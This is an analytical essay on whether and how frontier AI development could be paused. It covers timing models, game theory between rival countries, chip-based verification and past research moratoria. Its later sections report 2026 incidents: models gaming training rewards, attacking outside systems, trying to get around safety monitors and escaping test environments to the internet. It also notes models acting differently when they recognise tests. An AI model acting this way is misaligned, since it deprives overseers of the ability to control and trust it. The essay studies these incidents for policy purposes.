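The model offers only a choice between using AI and not using it, which is its largest gap for someone considering a pause. Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, but he doesn't calculate how long. He also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Many would find the first far worse, and they should accept less risk than the levels in his tables. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August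 2025 Houlden added a correction because an error in his code had kept it from finding the best answers. For some assumptions, a pause turned out to be better than none.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom makes waiting the central question. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and he counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, then launching gives people more expected years when

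(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives instead, the limit would be 33%. Most of the startling result therefore comes from the assumption about medicine.

When waiting is possible, safety work lowers the risk a little each year, but some people die before the launch. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

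Here p₀ is the risk at the start and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). If the starting risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the best wait is about eight months. The risk at launch would still be nearly 19%.

Bostrom then changes what people value. The forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays, all with the risk falling by a tenth each year:

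| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts the same | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after superintelligence is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| The same, and each extra year matters less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

With a starting risk of 5%, launching at once is the best choice in every row. Very slow progress on safety also favours an early launch in many cases, because waiting achieves little. When progress is very fast, the best wait is short because the safety work is soon finished.

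Bostrom's published model clearly overstates the harm of a short delay because it turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The world's 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of its population a year, because most people alive are young enough that few of them will die soon. Putting 0.75% into his formula raises the best wait in the first row from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

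Most critics have objected to Bostrom's focus on people alive today. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds it surprising from a philosopher whose earlier work did so much to draw attention to the far future. A commenter on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view as a complete ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't justify citing the paper's numbers as a reason to hurry.

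The best wait is much longer if future generations count. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, and those other dangers amount to 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the best wait is about 29 years, given the same starting risk of 20% and the same progress on safety. Binder still found that a risk of a few per cent could be worth taking. On this view, a quick launch at 19% risk would look sensible only if the other dangers were much higher or progress on safety much slower.

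### Pause now or pause later

In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before the critical system exists from the time between building it and releasing it. He assumes that once the system exists, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pauses at this stage usually last between a few months and a few years. If people could also choose how fast to build the system, they should often be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", hurrying through the earlier stage to reach the one where safety work is more productive.

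Many of the best pauses in his results last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, exactly the points at which he assumes that safety progress slows down. The recommended length therefore depends largely on his assumptions, and nobody knows how fast safety research will go with a system that doesn't exist. His more general point still holds. If researchers learn more in a month with the real system than without it, a late pause is worth more than an early one.

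But a late pause only helps if developers can contain the finished system while they study it. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were far from superintelligent, and they still broke into other companies. Developers may also fail to recognise the critical system when they have built it. Both risks are reasons to stop earlier than Bostrom suggests, even if developers then learn less from each month of research.

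Test results could also decide how long the pause lasts. In the last version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. A pause with a fixed end date can't adjust to test results. But this advantage depends on accurate results, and current models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test.

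## Would rivals stop too, and could a pause be checked?

If American companies stopped training stronger models but Chinese companies continued, stronger models would still come from China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical version of this objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

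Supporters of a long halt accept part of this. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A careful company with a reckless competitor faces the same problem, but a government can order all the companies on its territory to stop on the same day. Nobody can order the United States and China to stop. Each would need its own reason to stop and some way of knowing that the other had stopped too.

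### A game between two countries

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when such a reason exists. Suppose two equally advanced countries each choose whether to race or to pause. Winning is worth W, falling behind costs S, and a catastrophe costs each country L, whoever causes it. The chance of a catastrophe is q if one country races and p if both do. A country then scores:

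- 0 if both pause
- W − qL if it races alone
- −S − qL if it pauses alone
- W/2 − pL if both race, because they split the prize evenly on average

The table uses invented values, W = 10, S = 10 and L = 100, and two levels of risk.

| What a country does | Score if q = 5% and p = 10% | Score if q = 20% and p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, like its rival | 0 | 0 |
| Races alone | 5 | −10 |
| Pauses alone | −15 | −30 |
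| Races, like its rival | −5 | −25 |

At the lower risks, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country that races scores 5 instead of 0 if its rival pauses, and −5 instead of −15 if its rival races. So both race and score −5, although both would have preferred a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone would not make either country pause, since each gains by breaking it.

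At the higher risks, a country that breaks a joint pause falls from 0 to −10, so neither wants to break it. But if both are racing, neither will stop first, because pausing alone scores −30 and racing alongside the rival scores −25. Either situation can therefore last once it exists, and which one the countries end up in depends on how much they trust each other. They don't need much trust, because with these numbers pausing is the better choice if a country thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above one in three.

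A joint pause holds without enforcement if qL is greater than W, which in this example means that a single racer creates a risk above 10%. A country stops first only if (p − q)L is greater than S + W/2, meaning its own racing must add more than 15 percentage points to the risk. The leaders' beliefs about the danger therefore matter as much as their ambitions. An American who thinks China would never honor a pause may be assuming that Chinese leaders see little danger in AI.

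Inspections can sustain a pause even in the prisoner's dilemma, and even if they miss some violations, as long as they are likely enough to catch a cheating country before it has won. Suppose the rival discovers a violation early enough to resume its own work, so that both countries end up racing. The cheating country then scores −5 instead of 5, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. If discovery also brought sanctions that lowered its score by another 15 points, a chance just above 20% would deter it.

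### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues analyze a more detailed game-theory model about superintelligence. Their May 2026 paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. But the paper includes all its formulas, so readers can check the results.

One country leads and the other follows. A country that pauses takes every precaution, which in the model removes all risk from its own system. A country that races accepts a 15% chance of losing control of its system if it wins. The best choice depends on four quantities:

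- Δ, the leader's advantage in ability
- W, the advantage of winning over coming second, from 0 to 1
- C, the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- σ, the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence

If both take the same care, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a country that pauses multiplies the racer's odds by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. Writing R for the rival's chance of winning when both take the same care, a country keeps to a joint pause when

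C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))R − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)R − 1

The next table shows the values of C that these formulas give for one of the paper's cases, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The names in brackets are the paper's.

| Leader's chance of winning with equal care | Both race ("Preemption") | Trust decides ("Trust") | Leader pauses, follower races ("Subversion") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
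|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched countries can sustain a joint pause once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and anyone who takes extinction seriously would put that ratio far higher. But neither country would stop first until the ratio was nearly nine. A modest lead makes a joint pause harder to keep, because the follower would probably lose a careful race and so has more to gain by cutting corners. With a large lead, at some ratios the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake it, which is the outcome critics of a pause fear.

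Lower stakes make a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, for example because the loser would share in the benefits, the threshold for a joint pause between equals drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues conclude that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible favours a pause, but their formulas don't quite support this. In the model, one of the countries always builds superintelligence, so σ measures how much the outcome depends on luck and how little a country gains by being reckless.

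The assumption that a pause removes all risk is a more serious problem. Even when both countries pause, one of them eventually wins safely, so the model is closer to patient development than to a ban. If patient development still carried some risk, a pause would be worth less. The 15% risk, based on surveys of AI researchers, matters less than it seems. Reducing it to 5% raises the threshold for a joint pause between equals only from 1.6 to 2.9, because in this model a country that takes less risk also gains less speed.

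They acknowledge other limits to their model. It has only two countries, and each decides once and acts like a single person, although a president facing an election may choose differently from a country planning decades ahead. They expect more competitors to make a pause harder. They also accept that a pause in everyone's interest could still fail if nobody could check it.

The paper argues that governments increasingly see C as high. It cites the declaration on frontier AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in November 2023, and the public AI safety institutes founded afterwards. These are signs of concern, but founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. The United States founded one and still rejected Amodei's plan for pacing. The paper does show that racing isn't always the rational choice. But whether governments are now in the range where a pause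 would hold depends on how they see the danger, which the paper doesn't measure directly.

### Why inspectors would count chips

The chips that train frontier models fill buildings, use a lot of electricity and come from very few suppliers. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory they need. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to the data centre much as they track nuclear material.

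Inspectors who count chips can't detect a better training method, which may be a few pages of code that a researcher writes at home and emails to a colleague. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That one idea was worth around two years of ordinary progress, and counting chips would not have revealed it.

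Most proposals therefore limit training compute, but they disagree about the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists strict limits for four of them, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues chose the lowest limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. It would have blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. People could keep using those models, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ operations.

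A limit on training does not cover better prompting or extra computation at the time of use, both of which can make an old model more capable. Scher and colleagues argue that this is a reason to stop early, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which is far more intrusive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. If Amodei is right that AI has started to improve its successors, inspectors would have to start monitoring how people use models much sooner than the draft assumes.

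### The "pause button"

The "pause button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in June 2025 includes a chip register, which would give every powerful chip a digital identity at the factory and record each change of owner and location. Cloud computing companies would have to ask large customers who they were and what they planned to train. Governments could also set quotas on chip production to leave fewer chips for a secret training run.

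The closest thing to a pause button would be a licence that lets a chip perform a fixed number of operations, after which its owner must ask an authority for more. To begin a pause, the authority would stop renewing licences. This would work even for a chip with no internet connection, since the owner could load the licence from a disk. By one estimate, chipmakers could add this system to existing chips within a year through firmware, the software built into the hardware. But a skilled owner might alter the firmware or forge a licence.

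A sturdier version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that counts the chip's operations. Every intermediate result would carry a digital receipt, and an inspector could add up the receipts to find how much computation had gone into a finished model. This would take several years to develop.

Without such receipts, counting operations doesn't show whether chips are training a model or running one for customers. At a realistic speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips answering customers' questions for a month would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice a limit of 10²⁵ for one training run. A licence small enough to prevent that training run would also stop the chips from answering customers. The firmware version could therefore stop nearly everything in an emergency, but it would be a clumsy way to enforce a pause that lets existing products continue.

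The proposal also includes limits on how fast chips can exchange data, because training a model has usually required faster connections than running one. It acknowledges that these limits are becoming less effective. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed. A developer could also split a large run into smaller tasks that each stay within the rules. Another tool, model locking, would encrypt a finished model so that nobody could release it without a key from an outside body, but the company that trained it could still use it internally.

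Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest punishing violations with fines, prosecution, seizure of chips and loss of access to the machines and software needed to make more. As an example of a serious fine, they cite the $1.3 billion that American authorities imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. Companies would probably take such penalties seriously. A government that had decided to race would be harder to deter, and the proposal leaves open whether a national regulator or an international body would control the licences.

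### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues give that control to a council of the United States and China, which could later admit other countries. A technical body under the council would inspect sites and adjust the limits, but either government could veto its decisions.

A developer planning a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would have to show the technical body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Larger runs would be banned, with exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

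Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to register every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a monitored facility. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would stay at the facilities, use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

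The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. Small laboratories could therefore keep working without inspectors, while anyone secretly trying to pass the prohibited level would need either a bigger cluster or years of computing.

A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 such visits a year. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Penalties would begin with closer monitoring, the surrender of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a project was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb it. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters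 first and could still face attack afterwards.

The draft has a serious weakness in how it would catch violations, which is where it most needs to be strong. Challenge inspections and findings of a violation both require consensus in the council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites and findings against themselves. The two countries would then have to rely on their own spies and satellites, which the draft encourages them to use, and on the threat to resume the race or attack. Military and intelligence data centres could also receive less intrusive inspections to protect their secrets. That would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government planning to cheat would probably do so at one of those sites.

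Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept such a treaty soon, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with exchanges of information. This seems sensible even for someone who never wants to reach the final stage. A register of large data centres would help enforce a six-month pause as well as a halt of several decades.

### Could someone hide a data centre?

Finding hidden chips is probably the hardest task inspectors would face. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control registered chips, by cutting the power as a last resort. They also think governments could track new chips, because so few factories make them. But neither measure helps with chips hidden before the agreement began. Koopmanschap also helped write the "pause button" proposal, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty.

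Their detection figures come mostly from public research. The table combines these figures with the time each site would need to complete a training run at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100.

| Chips at the site, in H100s | What an observer could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost nothing; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |
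| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a small building, and a steady 10-megawatt load | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | A huge facility that is difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 12 days |

In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. With so few small facilities in the sample, that boundary is rough. Electricity records could help, although a data centre's steady load can look like that of a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant. Sales records help more. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

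All this assumes that the owner makes no special effort to hide. If a government did, the two authors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They point out that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers, which could make a pause easier to check than their analysis suggests. It could also be harder, because they leave aside legal obstacles and the question of how rival countries would check each other's work.

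How hard a pause would be to check depends greatly on its length and its compute limit. To complete a run of 10²⁶ operations during a six-month pause, a violator would need about 6,400 chips, not far below the size that satellites can usually spot. A limit of 10²⁴ operations over several years would be much harder to enforce, because a site with 100 chips could exceed it in four months. But under the draft treaty, registration alone would take up to 120 days, about two-thirds of a six-month pause, so governments could check a short pause only if they had built the system beforehand.

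### Better methods and scattered chips

The strongest technical objection to counting chips is that each chip becomes more useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² after a little over four years, and sixteen unregistered chips could then train it in a week. If progress continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be undesirable even if it were possible.

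They reply that the treaty would restrict research into stronger general-purpose AI, more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are essential to frontier development, so monitoring the most important ones might be feasible.

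Banning the research would probably slow progress, since most researchers want to publish, earn a salary and obey the law. Preventing all such research would be harder. The draft concedes that a project on a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Inspectors would have little to count, and would have to rely on interviews and informers. The ban is still essential to the plan, because a country that accepted the chip limits but allowed the research would see its protection weaken every year.

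Computing spread across many sites would be even harder to detect, because satellites would have no large building to find. The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, so splitting up an illegal cluster wouldn't make it legal. But somebody would still have to discover that the chips were connected. Ordinary gaming processors are another gap, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis.

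Hidden chips also age, and their owner couldn't easily replace them if inspectors tracked all new production. But after two years of ordinary progress in AI methods, 1,000 hidden chips that still worked would be as useful as 9,000 are today. A secret site would therefore become more useful at first, unless the research ban prevented that progress.

### Who would hold the power

A system for tracking every powerful chip and questioning researchers about their work could also help a government control its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this, and suggest narrow powers, shared control and openness as safeguards. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

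That reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or impossible, the treaty would create surveillance powers to prevent a danger that wasn't coming. Even someone who shares the forecast behind the treaty could prefer a smaller system of checks that covered large data centres and left researchers alone, and accept that it would work for only a few years.

Countries would also share the power unevenly. The United States and China could together amend the treaty through the council, while other members could only make suggestions. France, which has resisted depending on American and Chinese models, would have to let American and Chinese inspectors decide whether a French company could do a medium-sized training run. A larger council would be fairer, but the draft's consensus rule would give each new member a veto.

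## What happened when research was paused

No government has yet tried to stop AI training with inspectors or chip licences. But scientists and governments have paused other research, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work. In these cases one can check whether people stopped, who made them stop, and what they had gained by the time they resumed.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

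In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium might pick up a gene for a toxin, or one linked to cancer, and carry it out of the laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with this "recombinant" DNA. The first would have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the second would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Most other genetic research could continue.

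No government ordered this moratorium, and nobody could punish a biologist who ignored it. As far as anyone knows, all biologists complied. About seven months later, in February 1975, some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how most of the work could resume. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed them in later years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

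The public had a say only afterwards, and only in some places. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments there while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended allowing the experiments with extra safeguards, and the halt ended after seven months.

Supporters of an AI pause have good reason to like this precedent. Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause on only a short list of experiments, and it ended with rules that laboratories could follow. But few laboratories could do the work in 1974. A biologist who waited lost some months of research, while an AI company that waits could lose customers worth billions of dollars. Microbiologists also had decades of practice in containing germs. AI developers have no equivalent of the weakened bacterium, such as a powerful model that stops working if it is copied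 outside the lab.

In *Nature* in 2008, Berg argued that publicly funded scientists should deal with such concerns early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists already dominated frontier AI when the 2023 letter appeared.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

The nuclear test moratorium is a better guide to how rivals behave. The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons at the end of October 1958, as talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in early November, then stopped too. Each government enforced only its own promise, and no inspectors entered the other side's territory. The three countries still went nearly three years without a declared test. France, which had not promised to stop, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the others did not immediately resume testing.

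The three governments never agreed on an end date or a condition for restarting. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and it tested a weapon two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

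The Soviet burst of tests was an example of an overhang, because weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium and tried out their accumulated ideas when it ended. American scientists at Los Alamos had also kept working, secretly running experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, which they did not count as weapons tests. A limit on training compute would invite similar arguments about training runs just below the limit.

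Still, the moratorium kept fallout out of the air for almost three years, and in 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. They exempted underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell small tests from earthquakes. Governments might similarly be able to restrict AI training in huge data centres before they can agree on how to find small ones.

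Pausing AI development differs greatly from halting nuclear tests, though. Foreign instruments could detect a big nuclear test thousands of miles away, but a training run produces no such signal. The countries that stopped testing also kept the bombs they had and lost no sales by stopping.

### Risky virus research, 2014–17

The US government's next research pause began in October 2014, when the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch through the air. It also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The decision followed several safety lapses in government laboratories that summer.

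NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them. Scientists had complained that the definition of the paused research covered useful public health work as well as the experiments that worried people. Meanwhile, an advisory board weighed the risks and benefits with the help of a commissioned study. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them.

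The dispute continued under the new procedure. In early 2019 *Science* revealed that reviewers had approved, without any public announcement, two influenza projects from the laboratories whose experiments had set off the dispute in 2011. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding.

The 2014 funding pause lasted more than three years. In January 2012, influenza researchers had agreed to stop some experiments for 60 days, but did not resume them for a year. Both cases give some support to Bostrom's worry that short pauses become long ones. But a regulator that took three years to define dangerous virus research would have trouble with AI, where several generations of models can appear in that time. Withholding grants would also do little to slow AI development, because private companies pay for frontier models.

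### The company pauses of 2026

The first company pauses of 2026 came before the public calls for pacing. They mostly concerned reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments, which are the practice tasks and the software around them.

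In July and September, the companies disclosed that models under test or in training had reached outside computers or networks without permission. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended its higher-risk training environments. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

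OpenAI paused again in September, and this time the pause included internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the restart. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At the end of November Anthropic announced a delay to its next pre-training run. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

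| What stopped | How long | What had to change first | State in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to training environments, from April | About a month | Flawed environments repaired and certified again | Over |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer | Two weeks | Better isolation and monitoring | Resumed |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Stricter safety and security requirements | Resumed |
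| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Some weeks at most | New rules for sealing off and watching the tests | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | An automatic monitor, plus human review for some | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | Repairs to weaknesses found in test attacks | Resumed 1 October |
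| OpenAI: rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | A better balance of capability and unauthorised behaviour | Not part of the October restart |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better protection of weights and better alignment | Planned for January |
| Anthropic: general release of some newer models | No end date | Better filters against misuse | Still on hold on 30 November |

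None of these comes close to the pause the 2023 signatories wanted. OpenAI's two broadest halts lasted 25 days in total, and during the August halt it continued smaller training runs, other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its pre-training delay, Mynavi News reports. That delay moved a start date and didn't stop anything already running.

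Both companies also chose what to pause, enforced the pause themselves and decided when they had done enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and similar news reports mostly repeat the companies' statements, so they add little independent confirmation. OpenAI's delay of Astra has slightly more support, because a White House official told reporters that the company had informed the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

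OpenAI has since adopted a rule that works like a very small conditional pause. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is clearer than most promises to stop "if necessary" because it has a trigger, a deadline and people responsible for acting. However, it covers only a single piece of work, and OpenAI runs the monitor itself.

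### What the companies did with the time

Anthropic's April freeze has the best-documented results. Staff had been creating environments faster than the company could check them, and some environments rewarded cheating or contained tasks that nobody could solve honestly. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt its system for approving environments and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the assigned task). It returned the flagged environments to use only after repairs.

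In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating, then placed it in simulated tests. The model attacked simulated outside systems and tried to get around safety monitoring to raise its score. The same model before this training, and several models already on sale, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that training on bad environments can produce dangerous behaviour. But training only on such environments is much worse than a normal training run, so the experiment doesn't measure how much safer the freeze made Anthropic's products.

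The repairs were also incomplete. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms, and the company suspects that remaining flaws contributed to the incidents it reported in July. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed. A conditional pause could fail in the same way, because a test that doesn't detect the problem won't trigger the pause.

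OpenAI used its August pause to isolate its training systems, restrict their network access and extend its monitoring. In OpenAI's tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when given very hard tasks without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood. The retraining and the pause also happened together, so nobody can separate their effects.

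In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Controlling internet access had been one of the main purposes of the August work, but two weeks had not been enough to prevent the error. OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to put some of the new requirements in place, so the error may have been in an area the work had not yet reached.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some of the agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and announced that it had not found a route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, but the exercise exposed real faults, which waiting alone would not have done.

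METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research found several more weaknesses when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. In late October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, they said they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

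In spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from training to safeguards. It halted most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. More recently, Anthropic moved several dozen technical staff, mainly from its training and inference teams, to safety and related work, and was transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News.

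Moving researchers to safety work should also keep the overhang smaller, because they would not be improving training methods in the meantime. An outside regulator would find such a move hard to enforce, since the same researcher can often do either kind of work on the same model.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It said ongoing monitoring adds computation equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the July attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the value of the delayed research, which could be far higher.

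Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, NDTV reported in *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by 10% (an invented figure) and arrived six weeks late, the company would lose roughly $800 million, which it could afford with $131 billion on hand.

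The lost lead may hurt more. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as explaining that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in six weeks. According to the Associated Press, METR also estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its progress in general had sped up as much, a company delayed by six weeks now would lose as much progress as it would have lost in twelve weeks then.

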